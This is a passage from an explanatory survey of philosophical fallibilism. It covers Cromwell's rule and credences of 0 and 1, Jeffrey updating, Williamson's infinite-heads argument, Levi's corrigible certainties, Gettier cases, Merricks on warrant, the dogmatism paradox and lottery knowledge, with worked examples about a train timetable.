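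Her account also covers only claims that need a proof. It excludes the axioms from which proofs start, and it excludes the Minimal Principle of Contradiction because any argument for that principle would already rely on it. A universal fallibilist therefore can't cite Dehn or Kempe as evidence that such claims are fallible. The best historical evidence for that view is probably that Euclid's axioms, which for two thousand years seemed to describe physical space and to need no proof, turned out not to describe it exactly.

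## Universal fallibility as a rule for degrees of belief (from the 1950s)

Someone who wants to be able to change her mind even about something like Euclid's account of space might resolve never to be completely sure of anything. Since the 1950s, philosophers and statisticians have turned that resolution into a rule that no claim should be given a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), the statistician Dennis Lindley explained this measure by comparing beliefs with draws from an urn. For example, Mira's credence that her train leaves at 10:42 is 0.999 if she is exactly as confident of it as she would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 999 red balls and one white one. The rule appeals to universal fallibilists because, if nobody's grounds rule out error, it seems that nobody should be completely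 confident.

### Why a credence of 1 never moves

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, determines how far a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 0.999 corresponds to odds of 999 to 1, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008). He rolls a die, and a bell rings with a probability of 20% if the die shows a one and 10% if it shows anything else. The odds of a one are 1 to 5 before he hears anything. If the bell rings, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 2 to 5, which is a credence of 2/7, or about 29%.

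Suppose Mira starts with odds of 999 to 1 that her train leaves at 10:42. At the station, she sees 10:47 on the departure board, and the ticket clerk tells her the same time. This evidence is 10,000 times as likely if the train doesn't leave at 10:42 as if it does. Her new odds are 999 to 10,000, so her credence falls from 99.9% to about 9%.

If her credence had been exactly 1, her odds would have been 1 to 0. Multiplying the 0 by 10,000 still gives 0, so her odds would have stayed at 1 to 0 and her credence at 1. Stronger evidence of the same kind would make no difference. The only exception is evidence to which she had given a probability of 0, for which Bayes' rule would require dividing 0 by 0 and so gives no answer.

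Yudkowsky prefers to express odds in decibels, a logarithmic scale, because people can then add evidence instead of multiplying it. Mira starts at about 30 decibels, the board and the clerk provide 40 decibels of evidence against her belief, and she ends at about −10. On this scale 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 decibels apart, while 0.502 and 0.503 are less than 0.02 apart. A credence of 1 is infinitely far up the scale, so Yudkowsky concludes that absolute certainty would take infinitely strong evidence. He proposes that we stop counting 0 and 1 as probabilities, just as mathematicians don't count infinity as a real number.

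A change of scale can't establish this by itself. The gradient of a hillside goes to infinity as the slope approaches vertical, but vertical cliffs still exist. The scale does make it obvious that finitely many pieces of finitely strong evidence can't raise a credence from below 1 to exactly 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point. But someone could have a credence of 1 from the start, or could observe something that would have been impossible if the claim were false. Assuming that likelihood ratios are always finite means assuming that no observation has a probability of 0 on any hypothesis, which is already a version of the rule Yudkowsky is arguing for.

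### Cromwell's rule and regularity

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called a measure of probability "regular" if it gave a probability above 0 to every possible state of a simple, finite world. Philosophers now use "regularity" for the condition that only impossible things have a probability of 0. In 1955 Abner Shimony defended a condition of this kind with an argument about betting. If Mira has a credence of 1 that her train leaves at 10:42, she should think it fair to bet any sum on it even if winning would bring her nothing. She could lose money on this bet but could not gain any, whereas Peirce's rich man could have gained a cent by betting that twice two is four.

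The requirement that no possibility have a probability of 0 is popularly called "Cromwell's rule", a name Lindley suggested in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). It refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In a textbook, Lindley advised readers to keep a credence of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese. With a credence of 0, they would be unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

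Few people would knowingly be so stubborn, but it is easy to give something a credence of 0 without noticing. Lindley imagines a scientist who watches a long series of ones and zeros and assumes that each digit is equally likely to be either, whatever came before. After a hundred zeros in a row, she still thinks the next digit has a 50% chance of being a one, because her assumption gave a credence of 0 to the possibility that the source favours zeros. If she instead allowed the source to favour either digit to any degree, she would still give the next digit about a 50% chance of being a one when the digits strictly alternated. If she also let each digit depend on the one before, she would still miss a pattern that repeats every three digits.

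Lindley advised working with a simple model while keeping some credence for other models. He also thought that scientists need Cromwell's rule to settle disagreements. If one scientist gives a credence of 0 to a hypothesis that another takes seriously, no experiment can change the first scientist's mind.

### Truths of logic

The axioms of probability conflict with the rule because they give every truth of logic, such as "It is raining or it isn't raining", a probability of 1. Lindley accepted this and exempted logic from Cromwell's rule. For example, he said that the rule does not apply to the millionth digit of π, because a long and accurate calculation can establish the digit.

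Exempting logic doesn't help someone who hasn't done the calculation. If the truths of arithmetic count as truths of logic, as they usually do here, the axioms require Nadia to be 100% confident that 17 × 24 = 408. But she has only Owen's word for it, and he is right about half the time, so 50% seems more sensible. The axioms describe a reasoner who, unlike Nadia, never overlooks a logical consequence. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, on which a person's credences need only fit the logic and mathematics that she knows. By this standard, Nadia can be 50% confident until she knows the answer, and then she must be 100% confident.

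Some people want Cromwell's rule to have no exceptions. In *For Bayes*, a post on a philosophy forum, Crocker argues that beings who are not omniscient can't be certain even of simple logic in the demanding sense that credence theory requires. Yudkowsky defends a similar view in another post from 2008, "Infinite Certainty". He takes 99.99% confidence in a statement to mean that one could make 10,000 independent statements of the same standing and be wrong only about once. He doubts that people could do this even with statements like "53 is a prime number". Anyone who claims 99.9999999999% confidence would have to be able to make a trillion such statements, which would take a hundred lifetimes, and get only about one wrong.

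This is a good warning against overconfidence, but the result depends on which statements have "the same standing". A person who lists 10,000 primes from memory will make mistakes. She might make far fewer if she checked each number as carefully as she can check 53, which takes only four divisions. Hetherington's definition of fallibility had the same difficulty with ways of forming beliefs.

Yudkowsky also argues that even the probabilities of a die roll's outcomes don't add up to exactly 1, since the die might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. But this shows only that the six faces are not a complete list. If we add "something else happens", the total is 1 again. He anticipates this answer and dislikes it because it brings in what he calls a "magical symbol" for everything he hasn't thought of. He admits that without a total of 1, mathematicians would have to rederive many theorems,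 and he doesn't say how.

There is also a practical argument for keeping the axioms. Suppose Mira gives "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" a credence of only 0.9999, made up of 0.4 for rain and 0.5999 for no rain. She should then be willing to charge 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 59.99p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She would collect 99.99p and pay out £1 whatever the weather. Lindley mentions that such a set of bets, which guarantees one side a profit, is called a Dutch book.

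Someone who doubts logic can consistently reply that she isn't certain that exactly one of the tickets will pay, but then she has no way to calculate. This problem seems to come from standard probability theory rather than from universal fallibilism. The liability to error Haack had in mind includes mistakes in reasoning as well as ignorance of the world, and standard probability theory measures only the ignorance.

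### What a person has just learned

According to conditionalisation, the ordinary way of applying Bayes' rule, Mira's credence in any claim after she reads the departure board should equal her earlier credence in it given that the board shows 10:47. The claim that the board shows 10:47 has probability 1 given itself. So Mira breaks Cromwell's rule with her first observation, and no later evidence can persuade her that she misread the board.

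Williamson (2020) points out in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that this happens even with finitely many possibilities. If someone starts with regular credences and conditionalises, either nothing changes or some possibility drops to 0. Lindley's later statement of Cromwell's rule allows for this, because it reserves a probability of 1 for the logical consequences of what a person knows or assumes, and what she knows includes what she has observed. This version of the rule no longer protects her against mistakes in observation.

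Richard Jeffrey proposed a different way of updating in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green to him, but he concedes that it might be blue or even violet. The glance has changed his credences without making him certain of any claim about the cloth, and he now needs to work out how confident to be that it will sell tomorrow.

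| Colour | Credence before the glance | Credence after it | Credence that it will sell, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Jeffrey's rule is to multiply the new credence in each colour by the credence that the cloth will sell given that colour, and add up the results:

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.42

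Before the glance, the same sum gave 0.56. Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case in which one of the new credences is 1. If none of these new credences is 0 or 1 and the old credences were regular, the resulting credences are regular too, so a person can keep updating by Jeffrey's rule without ever breaking Cromwell's rule.

One complaint is that the order of the observations matters. Suppose one glance makes him 70% confident that the cloth is green and another makes him 50% confident. If each glance sets his confidence, he ends up with whichever number came last. Hartry Field showed in 1978 that the order makes no difference if we describe each observation by how strongly it favours one possibility over another, much as the odds form of Bayes' rule does.

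It is harder to explain where the 0.70 comes from. C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher of the previous generation, had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. On his view, the man should be certain that the cloth *looks* green and work out the probabilities from there. Jeffrey rejected this and held that it is "probabilities all the way down". His rule shows that learning doesn't require certainty, which answers the objection from conditionalisation. But the rule takes the 0.70 as given, so it can't be used to judge whether the man was justified in being that confident.

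### Endless heads

When there are infinitely many possibilities, even someone who has observed nothing may have to give one of them a probability of 0. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that the first ten tosses all land heads is 1/1024, and each further toss halves it. The probability that *every* toss lands heads must therefore be smaller than any positive fraction, which seems to leave only 0. The same is true of every infinite sequence of heads and tails, yet one of them will occur.

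Defenders of regularity answer that the probability could be an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematicians have had a rigorous theory of infinitesimals since the 1960s. Williamson (2007) argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* that infinitesimals don't help. Let *a* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *b* the probability that every toss *after the first* lands heads.

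1. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads and so must all the others. The tosses are independent, so *a* = ½*b*.
2. A run of heads that starts at the second toss is just like one that starts at the first, except that it begins a second later. So *a* = *b*.
3. Therefore *a* = ½*a*, and the only number that equals half of itself is 0.

The last step holds for infinitesimals as well as ordinary numbers. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects the second step. Only one infinite sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads on every toss after the first, because the first toss can be heads or tails. So *b* should be twice *a*. Howson adds that mathematicians had shown long before 2007 that every sequence can consistently have the same infinitesimal probability.

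Williamson also gave a version of the argument with a second coin, exactly like the first, which someone starts tossing at the moment of the first coin's second toss. The two coins should be equally likely to land heads every time, since it shouldn't matter when the tossing starts. The second coin's tosses should also be just as likely to be all heads as the first coin's tosses from the second onward, since these happen at the same times. Together these claims again imply that *a* = *b*.

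Howson makes the same reply to this version, but it is more awkward here. He has to deny that both pairs of probabilities are equal, which means saying either that starting time matters or that two identical coins tossed in step can differ in probability. He accepts that some exact symmetries fail when probabilities can be infinitesimal, but considers this tolerable because the discrepancy is itself infinitesimal and no experiment could detect it. His position is consistent, but it gives up part of what most people mean by calling the coins alike, only to keep a probability above 0.

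A defender of Cromwell's rule could instead restrict it to finite cases, as Lindley did in 1980. For continuous quantities, such as a length, he required only that the probability density never be 0, which still allows each exact length to have a probability of 0. Yudkowsky says nobody has ever measured anything infinite, and sees little need for infinity in the real world. These are reasonable answers if the rule is practical advice, but they don't make it a statement of *universal* fallibilism.

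The coin example also shows that a credence of 1 doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Williamson (2020) describes Indira, who knows that the chance of at least one tail is 1 and bets accordingly but, out of caution, doesn't form the belief that there will be one. If every toss lands heads, Indira has made no mistake, but someone who did form the belief would have been wrong, even with a credence of 1 that matched the chances.

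A credence of 0 doesn't always have to stay at 0, either. Suppose Indira learns that every toss after the first landed heads. She had given that a probability of 0, so she can't use Bayes' rule, which would require dividing 0 by 0. But her credence that *every* toss landed heads should clearly now be ½, since it depends only on the first toss. Popper had devised axioms that allow for this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. So a person may be able to revise credences of 0 or 1 if she has some other way to update when something happens to which she gave a probability of 0.

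### Levi's certainties

Isaac Levi developed another way for a person to change her mind about what she is certain of. According to Levi, everyone has at any given time a corpus, the body of beliefs that she treats as settled. She gives each of these beliefs a credence of 1 and spreads her other credences over the possibilities they leave open. But she may later have good reason to remove any belief about matters of fact from her corpus. Levi therefore called such beliefs infallible but corrigible.

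Mira, for example, might treat it as settled that her train leaves at 10:42. She packs, orders a taxi and makes no plans for any other departure time. Then she looks at the departure board and finds herself believing that the train leaves at 10:47. Her corpus now contains a contradiction, so she has to give something up, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine what. She might stop treating either time as settled until she has spoken to the clerk, give each a credence below 1, and go back to using Bayes' rule.

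Levi holds that Mira can have reason to give up a belief even if she is certain that it is true, because dropping a belief can lose her information but can't give her a new false belief. She may have to drop one because of a contradiction, as she did at the station. She may also choose to drop one so that she can fairly test an attractive rival theory, which she can't do while she treats that theory as impossible.

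Israel Scheffler, a philosopher at Harvard, thought this made certainty far too easy to attain. In *Fallible is as fallible does*, Scheffler (1983) accused Levi of dreaming "the impossible dream of reviving infallibility". He complained that Levi had declared philosophers' centuries-long search for certainty "always and everywhere successful".

The complaint is fair about the word "infallible". If Tom's corpus included the belief that Mira's train does not leave at 10:42, his belief and Mira's would both be infallible in Levi's sense, though one of them would be false. Levi could answer that Mira can't coherently treat her own belief as both settled and possibly false, so she has no error to allow for from her point of view. But this describes how she treats the belief, not her grounds for it, and the belief is still fallible in the ordinary sense. Levi's achievement was to explain how she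 could be certain of it now and later have good reason to abandon it.

If he is right, universal fallibilism doesn't imply Cromwell's rule. The implication would require a further assumption, which Levi rejects, that people should be less than certain whenever their grounds leave room for error. A person can also obey the rule without being open to revision. She might give her favourite theory a credence of 0.999 and then find an excuse to ignore every piece of evidence against it. A credence below 1 doesn't make a belief fallible either. If Descartes' argument had left Mira only 99% confident that she exists, she still could not have been mistaken in believing it.

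## Knowing without a guarantee: from Gettier to Merricks (1963 to 1995)

Cromwell's rule is about how confident Mira should be that her train leaves at 10:42, not whether she knows it. Peirce and Popper used "fallibilism" mainly for the view that people can be wrong about anything, or at least about any matter of fact. By the 1980s, many epistemologists used it for the view that people can know things without a guarantee. Gettier's three-page paper "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (1963) contributed a good deal to this change, though it doesn't use the word "fallibilism".

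### Gettier's case and what it assumes

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues that a belief can be both justified and true without being knowledge. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift while driving one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This follows from what he believes about Jones, since an "or" statement is true if either half is.

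In fact the Ford is rented, and Jones doesn't own one. But Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So Smith's conclusion is true, and he has good reason to believe it, but he surely doesn't know it.

Gettier stated two assumptions before he gave his cases:

- A person can be justified in believing something false.
- If a person is justified in believing one claim, deduces another from it and accepts the other as a result, she is justified in believing the other claim too.

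Gettier's assumption that a false belief can be justified is already a form of fallibilism, though it concerns justification rather than knowledge. If justification had to exclude error, Smith would not have been justified in believing that Jones owned a Ford, so the conclusion he drew from that belief would not have been justified either. An infallibilist about justification can therefore keep the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked.

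Rejecting the assumption about deduction helps less, because some cases of the same kind involve no deduction. *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit 2003) describes a man who sees what looks exactly like a sheep in a field and at once believes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a hologram, but a real sheep is standing out of sight over the hill. His belief is true and seems justified, and he hasn't inferred it from anything false. Such cases still need the assumption that a justified belief can be false, because the man would have had the same grounds if there had been no sheep.

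### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

Gettier refuted a definition of knowledge, but few philosophers concluded that evidence like Smith's is never good enough for knowledge. If Jones had owned the Ford, most people would say that Smith knew he did. Richard Feldman made this view, called fallibilism about knowledge, explicit in "Fallibilism and Knowing that One Knows" (1981). In the formulation that John Norton quotes in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, a person can know something even if she doesn't have "logically conclusive evidence" for it.

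Feldman's title mentions a second question, which is easy to confuse with the question of whether a person knows something. If Mira knows that her train leaves at 10:42, does she also know that she knows it? According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the simplest version of the principle is that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced the principle in 1962, and the two Ks come from his use of K for "knows".

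The principle can make fallible knowledge look impossible. It seems that to know that she knows when her train leaves, Mira would have to make sure that this is not one of the mornings when the timetable is wrong. If she could do that, she would have a guarantee, and if she can't, then by the principle she doesn't know when her train leaves.

One reply is to keep the two questions apart and reject the principle. A small child who reads the timetable can know when the train leaves without having any thoughts about knowledge. Another reply is to accept the principle and apply Feldman's formulation again. If evidence that falls short of a guarantee is enough for Mira to know about the train, similar evidence could be enough for her to know that she knows. For example, she has good reason to think the railway keeps its timetables up to date.

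Norton objects that if knowledge requires truth, nobody can know that they know a contingent truth, because the most anyone can have is strong evidence, which never settles whether a claim is true. (He thinks that Gettier's cases also stop being a problem once we drop that requirement.) But a fallibilist about knowledge will reply that strong evidence can settle this. On this view, Mira finds out that it is true that the train leaves at 10:42 by reading a good timetable, even though she could have read an equally convincing bad one.

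### Cohen's argument

Stewart Cohen gave the standard argument for fallibilism about knowledge in "How to Be a Fallibilist" (1988):

1. If people could know something only on evidence that entails it, they would know almost nothing.
2. People know a great deal.
3. So people can know something on evidence that doesn't entail it.

Premise 1 is plausible because, as Leite says, much of what people seem to know comes from evidence that doesn't entail it. Even the way the platform looks to Mira doesn't entail that she is standing on one, since she could have the same experience in a dream. Cohen required only that the evidence make the claim sufficiently probable, not that it entail the claim, which raises the question of how probable is enough.

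A sceptic will accept premise 1, reject premise 2, and keep the demand for entailment. Cohen opens by remarking that the acceptance of fallibilism is "virtually universal", which suggests that few epistemologists are drawn to this position. Most are more confident that people know what they had for breakfast than of any principle about what knowledge requires.

In *How Not to Be a Fallibilist*, Kyriacou (2023) argues that this confidence is suspect. He thinks that when fallibilists ask themselves whether people know a great deal, they tend to answer an easier question without noticing. Examples that come readily to mind then seem to confirm the answer, and the reasoning is circular. This is a fair warning against treating premise 2 as though it needs no defence. But the feeling that knowledge must exclude error could have an equally unflattering explanation, so the psychology doesn't clearly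 favour either side.

Cohen's argument supports fallible knowledge but does not establish whether every belief is fallible. Someone who thinks she is infallible about her own existence and simple sums can accept both premises, because such beliefs are a tiny part of what people know. Peirce's arguments support only universal fallibilism. A philosopher who holds that people know a great deal and that none of it comes with a guarantee therefore needs both kinds of argument.

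### The zebra and the painted mule

Even without the demand for entailment, a sceptic can still argue from particular possibilities of error. Fred Dretske gave the best-known example in 1970. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra", and seems to know that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted to look like one. But a well-painted mule would look the same to her, so it is hard to see how she could know that the animal isn't one. According to the principle of closure, anyone who knows some claims and competently deduces another from them knows that other claim too. So if she can't know that the animal isn't a painted mule, it seems to follow that she doesn't know it is a zebra.

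Cohen answered this kind of argument with the idea of *relevant alternatives*, which Dretske and others had developed. To know that the animal is a zebra, the visitor has to be able to rule out only the relevant alternatives, such as its being a lion or an ordinary brown mule, and she can do that by looking. Stine (1976) pointed out that the visitor had not looked for a paint can or tried paint remover on the animal, but said that in "zoos of integrity" she does not need to worry about the hypothesis that it is a disguised mule.

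Dretske concluded that closure fails. In his view, the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule. To keep closure, Stine and Cohen said that the relevant alternatives can change with the conversation. When people are just walking round the zoo, they can correctly say that the visitor knows both things. Once a sceptic has persuaded everyone to take painted mules seriously, it may no longer be correct to say that she knows either. David Lewis later built a full theory of knowledge on a similar idea.

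The weak point is the word "relevant". If the keepers had painted a mule last month, the visitor would probably have to rule out that they had done it again, so which alternatives are relevant depends on what actually goes on in the zoo. It also seems to depend on what the speakers have in mind. Norton complains that Cohen struggles to make the notion precise enough, and prefers a simpler answer to the sceptic, at least about deceiving demons. Norton argues that people should believe the world is as it appears, because the evidence supports that view and doesn't support a demon. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but a sceptic will say that a demon would have supplied exactly the same evidence, and will ask how believing the likelier story amounts to knowing it.

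### Merricks: can a false belief have what knowledge needs?

Smith's belief about Jones and Brown was true but lacked something that knowledge needs. Alvin Plantinga called this "warrant", and defined it as whatever "makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief". The definition leaves open what warrant is, but Merricks (1995) argued in *Warrant Entails Truth* that no false belief can have it.

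Many theories of knowledge already had this result. Alvin Goldman, for instance, proposed in 1967 that a person knows a fact only if the fact itself helped in the right way to cause her belief, and something that isn't a fact can't cause anything. But Merricks wanted an argument that would work for every theory. He asks us to suppose that a false belief could have warrant, and derives a contradiction:

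1. A person could reason from the false belief to a second belief, which would then have warrant too.
2. The second belief could be true by accident.
3. By definition, a true belief that has warrant is knowledge.
4. But nobody knows something that she is right about only by accident.

In one of his examples, Merricks believes that Jones owns a Ford Escort. The belief is false, but suppose it has warrant. Merricks infers that Jones owns a car. Jones does own one, because an aunt has just died and left him a Honda, though nobody Merricks knows has heard about it. Merricks's belief that Jones owns a car is then true and has warrant, so it should be knowledge, but it plainly isn't.

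An opponent can deny that warrant passes from one belief to the other. Merricks answers that people gain knowledge by this kind of inference all the time, so it must preserve warrant. Howard-Snyder and colleagues reply that this shows only that warrant passes when a person reasons from something she knows, which is therefore true, not whether it does when she reasons from something false. That is a good reply, and it leaves the argument with little support beyond the examples.

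Merricks has another argument, which doesn't need an inference. In one situation, his belief that Jones owns an Escort is warranted but false. A second situation is the same, except that a few seconds before he formed the belief, Jones's aunt died thousands of miles away and left Jones an Escort. His belief is now true by accident. It is hard to see how a death he has never heard of could take away the belief's warrant. But if the belief keeps its warrant, he would know that Jones owns an Escort, and again he plainly doesn't.

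This argument doesn't apply to necessarily false beliefs, because no accident could make them true. So an opponent could say that a false belief can have warrant only if it is necessarily false. On that view, a man could have warrant for his false belief that two and five make ten, but never for a false belief that there is a dog nearby. As Merricks says, it is hard to imagine a reasonable theory of warrant with that result.

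The argument now depends on whether the distant death could affect the belief's warrant. Merricks at first assumed that warrant depends only on a person's reasons for a belief and on what caused it. A well-known example counts against this. A man drives through a district where farmers have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn. He happens to look at a real one and believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers think he doesn't know this, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. If they are right, his belief lacks warrant because of barn fronts he has never seen, which were not among his reasons and did not cause the belief.

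Merricks (1997), in *More On Warrant's Entailing Truth*, dropped the assumption in answer to a criticism by Sharon Ryan. He relied instead on the weaker principle that if a belief has warrant in one situation and lacks it in another, something about the believer's position must be better in the first. The reliability of the believer's faculties and the layout of his surroundings can make his position better, but the belief's being false can't. Suppose a hologram of a pear fools him into believing there is a pear on the table. If someone now puts a real pear there, his belief becomes true by accident. His position was no better when there was only the hologram, so if the belief has no warrant now, it had none then.

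### The published reply

Howard-Snyder and colleagues propose that a belief has warrant only if, were it true, it would not be true by accident. A true belief that meets this condition isn't true by accident, so the condition excludes Gettier's cases. But a false belief can also meet it. In their zebra case, the keeper accidentally poisoned the zoo's only zebra last night and painted a mule to avoid disappointing visitors. A visitor's belief that there is a zebra in the pen is now false. If it had been true, this would most likely have been because the keeper hadn't poisoned the zebra, or had found another one. The visitor would then have seen a real zebra in the normal way, so her belief would not have been true by accident.

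They use the same condition to answer the argument about the aunt. Suppose that, in the situation where Jones owns no Escort, he has a dying aunt who has left him one in her will. Then the belief that he owns an Escort would be true by accident if it were true, so it never had warrant. Suppose instead that he has no such aunt and that no other accident of the kind is about to happen. Then giving him an aunt who dies and leaves him an Escort changes more than the date of a death, because the belief no longer meets the condition and so can lose its warrant. To prove his conclusion in general, Merricks would have to show that whenever a false belief might seem to have warrant, an accident that would make it true is about to happen, and there is little reason to believe that.

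The reply succeeds as a defence, but Howard-Snyder and colleagues stress that they are not claiming that any false belief actually has warrant. Moon, in *Warrant Does Entail Truth*, explains why the zebra example wouldn't show that one does. Even if the visitor would have known that there was a zebra had there been one, other things would have been different too, such as a zebra causing her belief. So the falsity of her belief may not be the only thing that keeps it from being knowledge.

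*Warrant Does Entail Truth* also offers a new argument for Merricks's conclusion. If warrant and truth were separate ingredients of knowledge, everything knowledge requires would have to come from one, the other, or the two combined. Knowledge requires being right by more than accident. Moon argues that neither ingredient can supply this, alone or combined with the other, because it is a relation between what makes the belief true and why the person holds it. But the condition that Howard-Snyder and colleagues propose seems to let the two supply it together. If a belief would not be accidentally true if it were true, and it is true, then it is not accidentally true. Moon could reply that this combination only guarantees the relation and doesn't constitute it, but his conclusion would then rest on a fine distinction.

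### Fallible evidence on either view

Merricks can be right without fallibilism about knowledge being wrong. He calls the view he attacks "fallibilism", but he uses the word for the view that a false belief can have *warrant*, and he says in a note that he has no quarrel with the more usual view that a *justified* belief can be false. The same note quotes Keith Lehrer, who thought Gettier's problem was to show "that a fallibilistic theory of epistemic justification is possible". Lehrer kept justification fallible and added a further condition for knowledge.

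Mira's evidence, for example, is the printed timetable, which doesn't entail that her train leaves at 10:42. But what turns her true belief into knowledge may also include the fact that this timetable correctly reports when the train leaves. That fact does entail that the train leaves at 10:42, so if the timetable had been wrong, she would have had the same evidence but her belief would have had no warrant.

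In *Fallibilism and warrant*, Penner develops such an account, on which a person knows something fallibly when her belief has warrant but could have lacked it. Such a belief can be fallible even if no false belief could have warrant. Merricks's conclusion is therefore compatible with people knowing things on evidence that leaves room for error. It only rules out explaining knowledge as truth plus something that a false belief could also have had.

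### May Mira ignore the departure board?

In 1972 Saul Kripke presented a paradox in a lecture in Cambridge that seems to show that anyone who knows something may be dogmatic about it. Gilbert Harman published a version the following year. Applied to Mira, it goes like this:

1. Mira knows that her train leaves at 10:42.
2. If it does, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, because it is evidence against something true.
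3. So Mira knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. A person may disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So Mira may disregard any evidence that her train doesn't leave at 10:42.

This can't be right, because if Mira sees 10:47 on the departure board, she should take it seriously. Harman thought the argument leaves out the effect of seeing the board. As *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* (2022) quotes him, new evidence "can change what I know". Before Mira looks up, she may well know that any evidence against 10:42 is misleading. Once she sees 10:47, she is no longer justified in being so confident, so she no longer knows when her train leaves or that the board is misleading. This is so even if the train does leave at 10:42.

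*Dogmatism and Dogmatism* reports that Roy Sorensen describes Harman as denying that knowledge is "hardy". Knowledge is hardy if no further evidence could take away a person's justification for what she knows. Peirce had leaned the other way in his fourth Lowell Lecture, suggesting that a person will always have reason to be confident of what she knows. Harman's view fits ordinary life better, since people can lose knowledge by forgetting and, it seems, by hearing a convincing lie.

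Kripke also worried about a decision that Mira might make in advance. While she still knows that her train leaves at 10:42, she could resolve not to look at the board. Harman's answer doesn't obviously forbid this, since she would never see the evidence that would take away her knowledge. John Biro's answer in *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* is more useful here. He says that people have to deal with evidence according to what they *think* they know, and that thinking one knows something doesn't make it true. Mira's resolution would do no harm when the timetable was right, but on a morning when it was out of date she would still think she knew the time, avoid the board and miss her train. If her grounds excluded error, there would be no such mornings, so fallibilists are especially well placed to give this reason for looking at the board.

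Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse argue that the two kinds of fallibilism imply conflicting policies. Suppose Mira knows that her train leaves at 10:42. Under fallibilism about knowledge, it seems she may dismiss anyone who says otherwise. But according to universal fallibilism, she might be wrong about this, as about everything else, so it seems she should look into the challenge. Many philosophers hold both views, and so would give her conflicting advice.

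Neither policy follows from the corresponding view alone. Fallibilism about knowledge justifies dismissing a challenge only when combined with step 4, and Harman's answer limits what that step allows. If the ticket clerk tells Mira that the time has changed, she can't dismiss him on the ground that she knows better, because after hearing him she probably doesn't know. Universal fallibilism implies that her grounds leave room for error, but not that every challenge deserves an investigation. If Peirce was right that a doubt needs a reason, Mira doesn't need to look into a stranger's suggestion that a demon has altered the timetable.

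The charge has more force when a challenge is not silly but is still too weak to destroy her knowledge. Suppose a passenger mutters that the trains are running erratically today. Mira still knows that hers leaves at 10:42, so by step 4 she may ignore him, even though glancing at the board would take no effort and might spare her a wasted morning. The best way to avoid the conflict is probably to stop treating knowledge as permission to ignore evidence. A pilot may know that the tanks are full because she watched the crew fill them, but she should still read the gauge before takeoff.

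## Lotteries, thresholds and long deductions: what fallible knowledge costs (1988 to 2025)

In 1988, Cohen held that people can know something on evidence that makes it sufficiently probable, but he saw that lotteries cause trouble for this view. Suppose Mira buys one ticket in a draw with a million tickets and a single prize. The probability that her ticket will lose is 0.999999. Her train is less likely to run than her ticket is to lose, because railways cancel far more than one departure in a million. Yet she seems to know that her train will leave at 10:42, and she doesn't seem to know that her ticket will lose.

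This is a difficulty for people who say that Mira can know about her train without a guarantee. Universal fallibilists who don't claim to know anything can avoid it by saying that both beliefs are fallible and that the one about the ticket is more probable.

### Lottery tickets

Most philosophers deny that someone can know from long odds alone that a particular lottery ticket will lose. If she could, then by considering the tickets one at a time she could know, of each of the 999,999 losing tickets, that it would lose. She also knows that one ticket will win, so by closure she could deduce which one and know the winning number before the draw, which hardly anyone accepts.

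This denial is hard to confine to lotteries. In *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), John Hawthorne discusses a man of modest means who seems to know that he won't be able to afford an African safari this year. If he won't be able to afford one, he won't win a big lottery prize this year, so by closure he would know that any ticket he buys will lose. Similarly, if the railway cancels one departure in five hundred without warning, Mira's train is rather like a ticket in a five-hundred-ticket lottery.

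Friedman and Turri's *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* tested what the public thinks. The researchers recruited 138 people online and gave each one of three stories about a woman called Abigail and her son. In one story, Abigail and her son see a man with a lottery ticket. The son says it might win the jackpot, and Abigail answers that it is a losing ticket. In the other two, they see a striped animal, either at a zoo or on a farm. The son says it might be a painted mule, and Abigail answers that it is a real zebra. Abigail is right in all three stories. Participants then said whether she "knows" or "only believes" this, whether she is justified, and whether there was any chance at all that the ticket was a winner or the animal a mule.

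| Story | She knows | She is justified | Some chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 11% | 83% | 96% |
| Zebra at a zoo | 78% | 96% | 71% |
| Zebra on a farm | 73% | 100% | 70% |

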